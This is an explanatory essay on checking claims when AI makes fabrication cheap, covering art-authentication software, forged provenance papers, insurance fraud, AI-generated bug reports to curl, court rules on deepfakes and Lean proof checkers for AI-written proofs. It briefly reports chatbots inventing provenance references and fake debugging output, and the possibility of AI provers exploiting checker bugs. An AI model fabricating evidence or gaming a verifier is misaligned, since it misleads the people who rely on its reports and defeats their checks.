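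The other evidence is mixed. Clovis Whitfield, the dealer who bought the Badminton picture in 2001, says it matches a description in a 1642 biography of Caravaggio, down to the dewdrops on the flowers. But a good copy would have the dewdrops too, and according to a 1642 record, a painter called Carlo Magnone had made one. A lute maker found many faults in the lute in the Wildenstein picture and none in the other two versions, which suggests that a copyist painted the Wildenstein picture.

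The Badminton picture has flowers on the table, like the undisputed Hermitage version, while the Wildenstein picture has musical instruments. Art Recognition's software analyzes composition and the placement of objects as well as brushwork, so some of the gap between 85.7% and 38% could come from the subject rather than the painter's hand. This makes it harder to accept the company's description of its analysis as a "tie breaker".

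### What the percentages measure

Art Recognition has built a separate program for each of more than 200 artists. Holland describes the training in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*. The company's art historians collect one set of photographs of accepted works by the artist and another of similar works by other people, including pupils, followers and forgers. The program divides each picture into small patches and learns which patterns separate the two sets. It then scores a new picture higher the more it resembles the first set and the less it resembles the second. Popovici told Holland that the company can only speculate about which patterns the software uses.

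An authentication program's score isn't necessarily the chance that the artist painted the work. *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that accepts a painting as a Rubens if its average score is above 0.608. *Samson and Delilah*, in London's National Gallery, scored 0.655 and passed. That score doesn't mean a 65.5% chance that the painting is genuine, because the program would have rejected a painting that scored 0.6. Art Recognition's software had given a 91% probability that the same picture was not by Rubens. The National Gallery says that no Rubens specialist doubts that he painted it.

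The base rate matters as well. Suppose Art Recognition trained its Caravaggio program on equal numbers of genuine and other works, and that its percentages are accurate for that mixture. A score of 85.7% then means that the picture's features favour Caravaggio by 6 to 1. To find the chance that he painted it, one multiplies the odds before the test by 6:

| Share of comparable pictures that are by Caravaggio | Chance after a score of 85.7% |
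|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% |

Copies of Caravaggio greatly outnumber his own paintings, so a figure near the bottom of the table is more realistic for a picture with no other evidence in its favour. Good documents or technical evidence would justify starting higher. Popovici told the press that "everything over 80 per cent is very high", but whether that is high enough depends on what else is known about the picture.

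### How well the software does in published tests

*Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (2023), co-written by Art Recognition staff, reports one of the most informative tests. Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues trained programs on three artists, then tested them on paintings left out of the training. The table gives results for the stronger of their two programs. "Imitations" include forgeries, copies and works in the artist's manner.

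| | Van Gogh | Modigliani | Raphael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals in the collection | 126 | 100 | 206 |
| Imitations in the collection | 19 | 21 | 99 |
| Originals accepted | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| Imitations caught | 71% | 58% | 93% |
| Imitations caught if the training set had none | 27% | 12% | 1% |

The program rejected one in five genuine Raphaels. If Art Recognition's commercial software has similar error rates, its rejection of the de Brécy Tondo is useful evidence but far from proof.

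Like deepfake detectors and single-image morph detectors, the program does badly on kinds of fake that were not in its training data, as the last row shows. A program trained only on Raphael and his contemporaries learns to recognise those contemporaries, and accepts nearly every deliberate imitation as a Raphael. Little-known artists are the hardest case, because there may be no known forgeries to train on.

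Image generators can help train forgery detectors. When Ostmeyer and colleagues added AI-made imitations of van Gogh to the training set, the share of human forgeries caught rose from 71% to 87%. Without any human forgeries in training, the share rose from 27% to 66%. For Raphael, the same addition raised the share only from 1% to 7%, so AI-made imitations are an unreliable substitute for human forgeries.

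All these figures rest on very few forgeries. The 19 fake van Goghs came from two forgers, Otto Wacker and John Myatt, and each round of testing used about three of these fakes. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the program would handle another forger with different habits.

Other studies use even less data. Afifi and colleagues trained their Rubens program on 113 paintings and tested it on 14. It got 12 of the 14 right, or about 85%, while a program that always answered "Rubens" would have got 9 right. Because the test was so small, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 96%. The program also rejected *Head of a Young Man*, which scholars accept as a Rubens. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (2026) uses between 7 and 25 images for each of seven British painters.

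The Bradford team went on to build a program that examines painting style instead of facial likeness. In *Deep transfer learning for visual analysis and attribution of paintings by Raphael*, Ugail, Stork and colleagues (2023) report 98% accuracy from a collection of 49 Raphaels and 49 other paintings. The others included works by Rembrandt, Peter Lely and van Dyck, who lived in the following century and would be much easier to tell from Raphael than a copyist. The team held back a fifth of the images, about 20 paintings, for testing. A single mistake among 20 would have lowered the accuracy to 95%, so the 98% figure presumably includes altered versions of the same pictures. The team also found that the program sometimes accepted imitations, and added a second check on brushstroke edges. They stress that a full authentication also needs provenance and material studies.

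The largest of these tests of specialised software appeared in October 2026. In *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*, Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) combined a program with an expert's guidance and methods that show which areas of a painting influenced the result. The program was 95.8% accurate on the paintings it classified with high confidence. The collection held 311 Rembrandts and 1,014 works by other artists, according to Pace (2026), in *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?*. Answering "not Rembrandt" every time would be right for 77% of that collection, so the program added a good deal. The result does not establish how well it would perform on forgeries made to deceive.

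General chatbots were much worse in 2025. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, tested six AI models on 39,530 paintings, asking whether each was by a named artist, once with the right name and once with a wrong one. One model's answer was nearly always no, and another's was usually yes. The best two were right a little over 70% of the time on both questions. None of the six classified the *Mona Lisa* as a Leonardo. These were small models and newer ones may do far better, but people were already uploading pictures to chatbots and believing the answers.

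### Learning from the experts' own list

A style program trained on scholars' attributions also learns their mistakes. Wacker sold more than 30 fake van Goghs in the early twentieth century, and many of them entered the standard van Gogh catalogue. A program trained on that catalogue would have learned to accept Wacker's style as van Gogh's. Scholars have since removed the Wacker fakes they know about, but similar errors may remain in other catalogues. The Rembrandt Research Project, which began in 1968, downgraded many accepted Rembrandts and restored paintings that scholars had long excluded.

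The curator and art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that researchers can't check commercial results without access to the company's software and data. Art Recognition answered part of this criticism by publishing its Raphael images, so anyone can now see which pictures the company treats as genuine and dispute the selection.

Human experts have become more reluctant to give opinions on authenticity. Sula reports that the Andy Warhol Foundation spent $7 million defending a lawsuit over its authentication decisions, after which several artists' foundations stopped authenticating works. Software may fill part of the gap. In late 2024 a Swiss auction house used Art Recognition's analysis to support the sale of three works, including a watercolour by Marianne von Werefkin that had little other evidence of authenticity and sold for 15,000 Swiss francs. But according to Sula, Art Recognition's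 terms forbid clients to use its software as evidence in court, so a buyer misled by an incorrect percentage might have trouble using it in a lawsuit.

### Dating the materials

Scientists test the object for anything that did not exist when the artist was alive. Each pigment, binder and varnish has an earliest possible date. Chemists first made synthetic ultramarine in the 1820s, for example, so a painting with it in its original layers can't be from the seventeenth century.

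The case of the forger Han van Meegeren shows that chemical evidence can be much stronger than an expert's eye. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Vermeer, acclaimed van Meegeren's *The Supper at Emmaus* as a Vermeer, and Dutch museums bought his fakes. Van Meegeren confessed in 1945. Fu and colleagues report that later analysis found synthetic ultramarine and phenol-formaldehyde resin in his paintings. The resin is a twentieth-century plastic, so Vermeer, who died in 1675, could not have used it.

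Radiocarbon dating works on anything that once lived, such as a linen canvas, a wooden panel or the linseed oil in paint. A plant takes in radioactive carbon-14 from the air, and after it dies the amount falls by half about every 5,700 years. The remaining amount shows roughly when the plant was alive. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the atmosphere, which gives laboratories a clear marker for recent forgeries. Oil from flax that grew soon after those tests contains far more carbon-14 than any oil Raphael could have used. However, the method dates the plant rather than the painting, so an old canvas doesn't show when somebody painted on it.

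Better image generation doesn't help a forger with any of this. A forger can use a generator to get ideas for a composition or imitate an artist's style on a screen, but somebody still has to make a physical object, and the materials are the hard part, as they are with counterfeit banknotes.

As Sula explains, science can prove that a painting is a forgery, but can almost never prove that a particular artist made it. Earlier tests on the de Brécy Tondo found pigments in use in the sixteenth century. These could have been used by Raphael or by one of his many copyists, and the art historian Lisa Pon told Scientific American that a later copyist might have chosen old pigments deliberately. Radiocarbon dating is also unlikely to settle the attribution of *The Lute Player*. Caravaggio painted the original in the 1590s and Magnone had made his copy by 1642, and the method is seldom precise enough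 to separate dates so close together.

Forgeries of twentieth-century art are harder to detect in the laboratory because many of the original materials are still sold. Even so, according to Afifi and colleagues, a 2020 scientific study at the Museum Ludwig in Cologne concluded that almost half of the works it examined, all previously attributed to Russian and Soviet modernists, were fakes. Forgers have targeted that movement more than almost any other, so the proportion doesn't apply to museums in general.

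Laboratory tests can be expensive, and some require a sample of the paint. A program that analyzes style needs only a photograph, which makes it an attractive first check. But a photograph leaves out the physical evidence that a forger finds hardest to fake. Remote identity services have the same problem when they accept a picture of a passport.

### Certificates and invoices from chatbots

Paperwork is the evidence that AI has most obviously made easier to fabricate. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that art insurers and loss adjusters, who investigate claims for insurance companies, were receiving AI-written documents. Wilkins, in *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*, quotes Olivia Eccleston, an art specialist at the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that chatbots were helping fraudsters forge invoices, valuations, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity.

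In one case, an adjuster received dozens of certificates supporting a claim for a collection of decorative paintings. They looked convincing at first. According to ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation*, the identical description for every painting gave them away. Wilkins says instead that the clues were in the files' metadata, the hidden information about how and when they were created. Both may have played a part.

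Some owners submit false documents in good faith. *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (ArtDependence, 2025) describes owners who asked a chatbot about the history of their paintings and believed the references it invented. A researcher at the provenance firm Flynn & Giovani explained that a chatbot has to come up with an answer and, given enough information, will guess. These owners may then sincerely repeat the invented history to a buyer, so a checker who relies on the seller's manner gets no warning.

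These false records are easy to expose by looking up the source, for example by checking whether an exhibition catalogue lists the painting. But the check takes time and may require a trip to a library, while a chatbot can produce a false record with almost no effort.

The people quoted disagree somewhat about how much AI has changed document fraud. Filippo Guerrini-Maraldi, who heads the art business at the insurer Howden, says he has seen many fake documents and that AI has made them more realistic. Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns thinks AI makes an old practice a little easier and faster, since a fraudster no longer has to invent a professor. Grace Best-Devereux, an adjuster at Sedgwick, is more worried. She checks metadata for signs of AI, but says she may soon be unable to tell from the text alone that a document needs investigating.

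She is concerned about the first glance, when adjusters decide which documents to check properly. If they can no longer spot fakes by their poor wording, they will have to investigate more documents or choose them in some other way, such as by the size of the claim. None of the accounts includes the number of AI-written documents insurers have received or the share they caught.

### What exposed the forged papers at Sotheby's

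In October 2022 Andrew Crowley asked Sotheby's in London to sell three stone figures, supposedly at least 3,000 years old and from the Greek islands. He said he had inherited them from his grandfather, and supplied invoices from a London dealer dated 1976. The auction house's specialists noticed inconsistencies and called the police.

The Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit* reports that the invoices imitated typewritten pages but came from a modern printer and used a typeface that did not exist until 2001. Detectives traced the typeface's designer in the United States and obtained a statement with the FBI's help. Someone had imitated the dealer's embossed logo with a pen or an artist's tool. Crowley pleaded guilty, and in May 2026 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

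The police account doesn't mention AI, but it shows which checks would still work against AI-written papers. Fluent wording would not have changed the age of the printing. Nor would it have helped with facts recorded elsewhere. Pryor (2026), in *Man jailed as Sotheby’s due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, found that no John Crowley was registered in 1976 at the address on the invoice. (Despite the headline, Crowley did not go to prison.)

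Pryor adds that the judge seems to have accepted that Crowley believed the figures were ancient, although expert evidence suggested they were not. Someone may therefore forge papers for an object they think is genuine. False papers don't prove that an object is fake, and the papers for a genuine object may still be forged.

An earlier fraud failed in almost the same way. Aleksander Ribnikov offered an auction house a supposedly ancient Greek bowl for £80,000 to £100,000, with papers recording its purchase in 1987. According to Art Law & More's *Fraudster forged provenance documents in a Poundland notebook* (2017), the papers were in a notebook from the discount chain Poundland, made after 2013. Like synthetic ultramarine in a "Vermeer", the paper was made too late to be authentic.

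A PDF invoice has no paper or ink that can be dated, so the checker has to rely on its wording, its metadata and other people's records. If the transaction is old enough to have had a paper invoice, the checker can ask for the original and date its paper and ink.

### Tampering with the archive

Other people's records are a good check only if nobody has altered them. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Drewe sold paintings that John Myatt had made in the styles of Matisse, Giacometti, Chagall and others. Pryor reports that Drewe also tampered with documents in the Tate gallery's archives to support the paintings' false histories. A buyer who checked the seller's story against this respected archive could have become more confident that a fake was genuine.

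Later checks against a corrupted archive help the forger, as do later checks against a morphed photo that a passport office has accepted. Drewe had to corrupt a particular archive, which takes more effort and risk than writing a certificate. AI does little to reduce that effort or risk when the records are on paper.

Prada (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Help Find Art Looted by the Nazis*, describes an AI tool that looks for clues in scattered archives, while experts still verify any possible claim for a work's return. When searching takes less work, a researcher can compare a document with many independent archives instead of one, and a forger would find it hard to tamper with them all. But a search tool will return a planted record as readily as a genuine one, so the result is only as reliable as the archives.

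### The forgeries that never become cases

Every forger in these cases was caught. The cases leave out forgers who chose the right typeface or sold to someone who didn't ask questions, and who may well be more skilful. They can therefore show that a particular check can expose a fake, but not how often it does. Popovici says her company's software identified every painting by the forger Wolfgang Beltracchi that she tried it on. Those are also known fakes, and her claim would mean more alongside the software's rejection rate for genuine paintings by the artists he imitated.

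Estimates of how many forgeries remain undetected are rough. Art Experts Canada, an authentication firm, removed more than 50 fake paintings in the style of the Canadian artist Norval Morrisseau from the market in the first seven months of 2026. Its chief executive believes that 4,000 to 6,000 are still in circulation (Karamali, 2026, *Is Canada's art scene ready for AI?*). If so, the firm had removed about 1% of them. The estimate may be biased because it comes from someone whose business is finding fakes, but even if it is several times too high, most of the forgeries are still in circulation.

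Court cases also lag far behind the technology. Crowley approached Sotheby's a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the court sentenced him three and a half years later. If other cases take as long, a fraudster who submitted AI-written papers in late 2025 might not appear in court until 2029. So although no conviction so far has involved AI, that is almost no evidence of how much forgers use it now.

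Over six years, authorities in Geneva examined the provenance of 15,000 antiquities from one dealer, Phoenix Ancient Art. Such a total is not usually available. Noce (2023), in *Antiquities dealer Ali Aboutaam given 18-month suspended sentence by Geneva court*, reports that only a handful lacked proper documentation, although the gallery's founder admitted using forged provenance documents. That is a very low rate for a dealer under criminal investigation. It could mean that forged papers were rare in the collection, or that some were good enough for investigators to accept.

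## Institutions that receive cheap fabricated submissions

An auction house can spend days on one seller's invoices and refuse the object if something looks wrong. Insurers, lenders, software projects, journals and courts have less choice, because strangers send them documents and expect a decision. Fabricating another page costs the sender almost nothing, but the receiver has to pay somebody to check it. Few of these institutions publish how many fabrications they get. The best record comes from curl, an open-source software project whose lead developer publishes its numbers.

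### Insurance claims and loan applications

British insurers detected about £1.16 billion of fraudulent claims in 98,400 cases in 2024, according to industry figures in the trade magazine Insurance Times. The number of cases rose 12% from the year before. These figures cover every kind of fraud, including staged car crashes and small exaggerations, so they don't measure AI fabrication. Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told the magazine that the true frequency of fraudulent evidence is "still not consistently quantified".

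Most other statements about the scale of the problem are impressions. Jon Bethell of the insurance broker Verlingue describes claimants who ask AI to add a leak and a cracked ceiling to a photo of their living room. He believes that if every claim at a large insurer came with a fake receipt, the receipts would get through because the staff are so busy.

Lenders hear similar warnings. In *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026), Richard Atkinson, who runs Experian's fraud and identity business in Australia and New Zealand, says that finding fake payslips and bank statements by manual review is "nearing on impossible", and that the fakes improved sharply when a new image generator came out in November 2025. Experian sells fraud checks, so it benefits if lenders lose confidence in their own manual reviews.

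In the same week, an Australian government project reported suspect mortgages worth potentially hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that also doesn't isolate AI-made documents. The investigators found the loans by analysing data from ten large banks, a method that doesn't depend on how convincing any single payslip looks.

Insurers inspect large claims in person, but Bethell says they can't afford to send someone to inspect every £2,000 claim. Suppose a visit costs £200 and always exposes a wholly invented claim. Visiting every £2,000 claimant would then save money only if more than one claim in ten were invented. A video call that cost £20 and worked equally well would save money if more than one in a hundred were invented.

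*Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, recommends live video calls in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. The claimant has to respond to unexpected requests immediately, whereas they could take their time altering a photograph. The briefing also suggests asking for several photos from different angles, original files, or paper documents by post.

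Some insurers make checking harder for themselves. Gilham says their systems can strip the metadata from photos as claimants submit them. Metadata reportedly helped expose AI-written art certificates, and storing the original files would cost little. Gilham also sees claimants starting to dismiss insurers' own digital evidence as AI-made, so insurers need a good record of where that evidence came from.

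Exaggerated claims are harder to deal with than invented ones because part of the loss is real. Many policies allow the insurer to refuse the whole claim if the claimant lied. Debevoise says insurers often pay the undisputed part when their proof of fraud isn't conclusive. This protects honest people whom the insurer wrongly suspects, but someone caught exaggerating may lose only the exaggerated amount.

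### The flood of reports at curl

curl is a program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion installations, from phones to cars. For years the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a security flaw, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's estimate that one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, and that chatbots had reduced this to one in 20 or 30.

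One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of a web protocol. It named a function that did not exist in curl and included fake debugging output. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

The curl project first tried several simple remedies. It asked reporters to declare any use of AI on a form, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, and curl then ended the bounty. By then, the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries.

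The junk soon stopped, but the reports did not. Stenberg described the change that April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on his blog.

| Period | Number of reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Starting point | About 15% |
| 2025 to early 2026 | More than double | 3–5% |
| From March 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

Nearly all the recent reports involved AI. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026).

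At most about five of every 100 reports that arrived in 2025 were real. After March 2026, the project received about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and about 31 of them were real. The maintainers therefore had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and announce in public security advisories, work that a false report didn't require once they had identified it as false.

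AI tools were finding real flaws even when junk reports were at their worst. Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 that people who used such tools and checked the results had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. AISLE, which sells one of these tools, says that curl credited its software with 24 code changes and that five of its findings became registered vulnerabilities.

The most serious AI-assisted find came in September 2026. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it describe a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with the company's new code scanner and reported to curl. It could have let a malicious server run code on a user's computer, although Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed. curl had announced only two other flaws of that severity since 2021. The team confirmed this one within hours and released a fix on 14 October, two weeks ahead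 of schedule.

### What a rerunnable demonstration proves

Tong's report came with a complete package for reproducing the flaw. A reproducer is a script or small program that triggers a flaw when run. The maintainer runs it against a genuine copy of curl, so the reporter can't simply invent the result. The apparent evidence in the fake report from May 2025 was a written log of a test, which the maintainers had to take on trust.

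Reproducers used to be hard for reporters to write, but Stenberg says AI tools now often produce good ones from "a prompt or two". A tool that can run its own test can also discard a false finding before anyone sends it.

Several things changed at curl in early 2026, so it's hard to say how much reproducers contributed. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but in February Stenberg's first impression was that this might not make much difference. In April, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they were also getting more and better reports, and ending curl's bounty can't have caused the change at those projects. Better tools are the most likely main cause, and reproducers are probably one way they help.

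A reproducer proves that something happens, which is only part of what a project's maintainers need to know. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer, and curl's maintainers assessed them.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

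Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real fault, but only five of those faults mattered for security. The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Someone who knows how people use the software still has to decide whether a fault could hurt anyone, after reading a report that may run to hundreds of lines.

### Scientific journals

This problem is harder for journals, because they can seldom test a paper against anything the authors didn't supply. Paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or worthless manuscripts and sell places on the list of authors, were flourishing before chatbots. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 papers from its Hindawi journals, many from special issues in which fraudsters had corrupted the peer review. It then dropped the Hindawi name. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated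 in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles had been doubling every year and a half, compared with about every 15 years for the scientific literature as a whole.

These counts include only papers that someone suspected, so they understate the total. They also don't measure how much AI contributed. A journal that screens for AI-written prose will flag honest researchers who used a chatbot to improve their English, and will miss a fabricated experiment that a person wrote up.

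Some of the recent growth involves real data. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues examined formulaic papers that each link one health condition to one factor in a large American health survey. An average of four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Publishers including PLOS and Frontiers have since tightened their rules for papers based on open health data.

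A reviewer can rerun the analysis in one of these papers, because the survey is public and nobody doubts the data. But even if the numbers are correct, the finding may be worthless if the authors tried hundreds of combinations and reported the one that came out well. Rerunning the code proves even less when the dataset is private, since invented data will give the same result every time. Repeating the experiment would be like running a reproducer on a genuine copy of curl, but it may cost as much as the original study.

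### Recordings in court

US federal judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed them in January 2026 for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules of evidence. It received replies from 931 judges, 45% of those invited. Fifteen of them said a litigant had challenged an image, video or recording as a deepfake. They reported between 24 and 28 challenges in total over 2024 and 2025.

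The survey counted accusations, and a successful fake may never prompt one in court. One judge described an informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The prosecution later dropped the case without explaining why. The details emerged in open court only in January 2026, at the informant's sentencing. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established whether AI produced the evidence.

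Currently, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and a witness who was there can usually supply that. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a stricter two-step test that the committee has drafted as Rule 901(c).

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Simply calling it a deepfake isn't enough.
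2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake may have fooled the witness too.

The first step puts the initial burden on the challenger, which stops a litigant from forcing an opponent to prove every recording genuine. It could also defeat someone who knows a recording is fake but can't pay an expert to say so. The survey is somewhat reassuring, because only 3% of the judges who described what they would ask for said expert evidence. Others would accept an affidavit or a good reason for doubt, such as a picture that places someone in a town they have never visited.

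In September the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight items concern how a recording looks or sounds. This fits the laboratory findings on how well people judge recordings by eye and ear, but it favours parties who keep good records. A large company can usually produce the original file and its history, while a tenant with a video forwarded by a neighbour may not be able to.

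The other proposal, Rule 707, deals with evidence that everyone knows came from AI, such as a program's opinion on whether two artworks are similar. Anyone offering such output without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule would presumably cover a detector's classification of a video as fake. Under the May 2026 redraft, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

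The Justice Department objected to the earlier version partly because of its cost, saying very few litigants can afford to hire an expert as a precaution. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In response to those who wanted to wait, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

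Neither rule is close to taking effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee decided in May to study both further, and its parent committee agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says Rule 707 is more than three years away at the earliest. Furman's report says the committee wants the deepfake rule ready in case courts need it, because rules take so long to make.

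In October the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Brinsa notes that Anderson and another panellist, from Meta, work on labels and watermarks for AI content, which become more important if detection fails. They also know the generators well, so their pessimism deserves some weight, though it is still a forecast. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the whole project.

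The Civil Rules Committee of Ontario, Canada, has drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and planned to release the text in November, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

### Whom each remedy shuts out

The most effective change for lenders is to check information with its source instead of relying on the applicant's documents. A lender can get account records from the applicant's bank, with permission, and confirm a salary with the employer or the tax authority. It has to find the employer's or tax authority's contact details itself, because a forger who invents a payslip can also invent a telephone number to confirm it. This method works badly for people paid in cash, recent immigrants whose records are abroad, and anyone whose former employer has closed. It doesn't work at all for photographs of damage,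 such as a wet ceiling, because there is no issuer to check with.

A deposit makes the sender pay for some of the checking. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 for each real flaw. Senders would break even only if half their reports were real. Even in good years, only about one in six reports to curl was real, so honest researchers would lose money.

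Under the old bounty, however, a $10 deposit would have been too small. Someone who succeeded once in 25 reports would have paid $250 in deposits and collected at least $500. To deter people who know their chances, a deposit has to exceed the reward multiplied by the probability of success. Many of curl's worst reporters believed what the chatbot told them, so they did not know their chances and might have stopped only after losing a few deposits.

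Refunding the deposit for any report of a real bug, even a harmless one, would be fairer to careful reporters. But a deposit would still exclude students and people who can't easily make international payments. At a journal, a submission fee would be hardest on researchers in poor countries, and might do little to deter a paper mill's customers, who are already paying for the paper.

Requiring proof that is quick to check shuts out people who have noticed something real but can't demonstrate it. At curl, AI has probably made that group smaller by making reproducers easier to write. In insurance, requiring a live video call excludes people without a suitable phone or connection, and those who had to clear up the damage before anyone could see it. Insurers could still visit these claimants, which would cost much less than visiting everyone.

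Stenberg's team accepted no vulnerability reports for curl during July 2026. Limiting submissions to people with a track record would have been a poor choice, because most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters. The maintainers recovered, and Stenberg knew of no harm to users, although he said it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them, but this lets attackers read the reports before a fix is ready. Courts have much less freedom to refuse submissions, since a litigant may have only one recording and one chance to use it.

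Automating the first review spreads the burden more widely, and its fairness depends on how the institution treats flagged submissions. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 small claims, of which 100 include fabricated photos, and its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims. The software flags 288 claims, of which 198 are honest. If the insurer denies all 288, it rejects more than twice as many honest claims as fabricated ones. If it instead makes a £20 video call to each flagged claimant, it spends £5,760, compared with £200,000 to call everyone, and the honest claimants it calls each lose a few minutes.

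## Checking what AI systems claim

The maintainers of curl can test a bug report by running the script that comes with it, though they still have to judge whether the fault matters. Mathematicians can automate more of the checking with a proof checker, a program that tests every step of an argument. In autumn 2026, proof checkers let them accept AI-written proofs that hardly anyone had understood. Most claims by AI systems aren't mathematical, and checks on programs, experiments and everyday facts are weaker or require more resources.

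### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes the statement of a theorem as code, then writes a proof or has an AI system write one. Lean translates the proof into a minimal language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this design lets people use elaborate software to find proofs without having to trust it. As with checking a digital signature, the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill.

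The author of a Lean proof can still leave a gap or add an assumption, so Lean has a command that lists every assumption a proof uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if their author might be trying to cheat. Whoever wants the proof should write the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. A tool then checks that the AI system proved exactly that statement, using only permitted assumptions, and that several independently written kernels accept the proof.

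Using several kernels guards against bugs in any one of them, but it doesn't always work. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recounts that in July 2026 both Lean's own kernel and a separate one accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. By October Lean came with four additional kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one of them, con-leche, which has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent and was checked by the official kernel, so some trust in both is still necessary.

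Breitner supervised the AI models that wrote con-leche and has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless somebody asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can give even slightly better approximations than the standard method, unless P equals NP. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the proof came with Lean code, so mathematicians had strong evidence that it was correct before they knew how it worked.

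According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians rushed to check the code and, Breitner reports, used con-leche to do it.

Proof checkers can also find mistakes in human work. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they exposed were minor, such as typos, but 34 deviations from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group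 Theorem* (2026) explains that the published proof of this step was wrong, although the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their own proof takes a different route.

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean or a similar language took so much work that mathematicians rarely did it. 韩 (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that 15 people spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification. A team using AI formalised that theorem and three later ones in seven months. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Anthropic's Claude turned a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is about 100,000 lines per page, presumably because the code must also prove results that the paper takes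 from earlier work.

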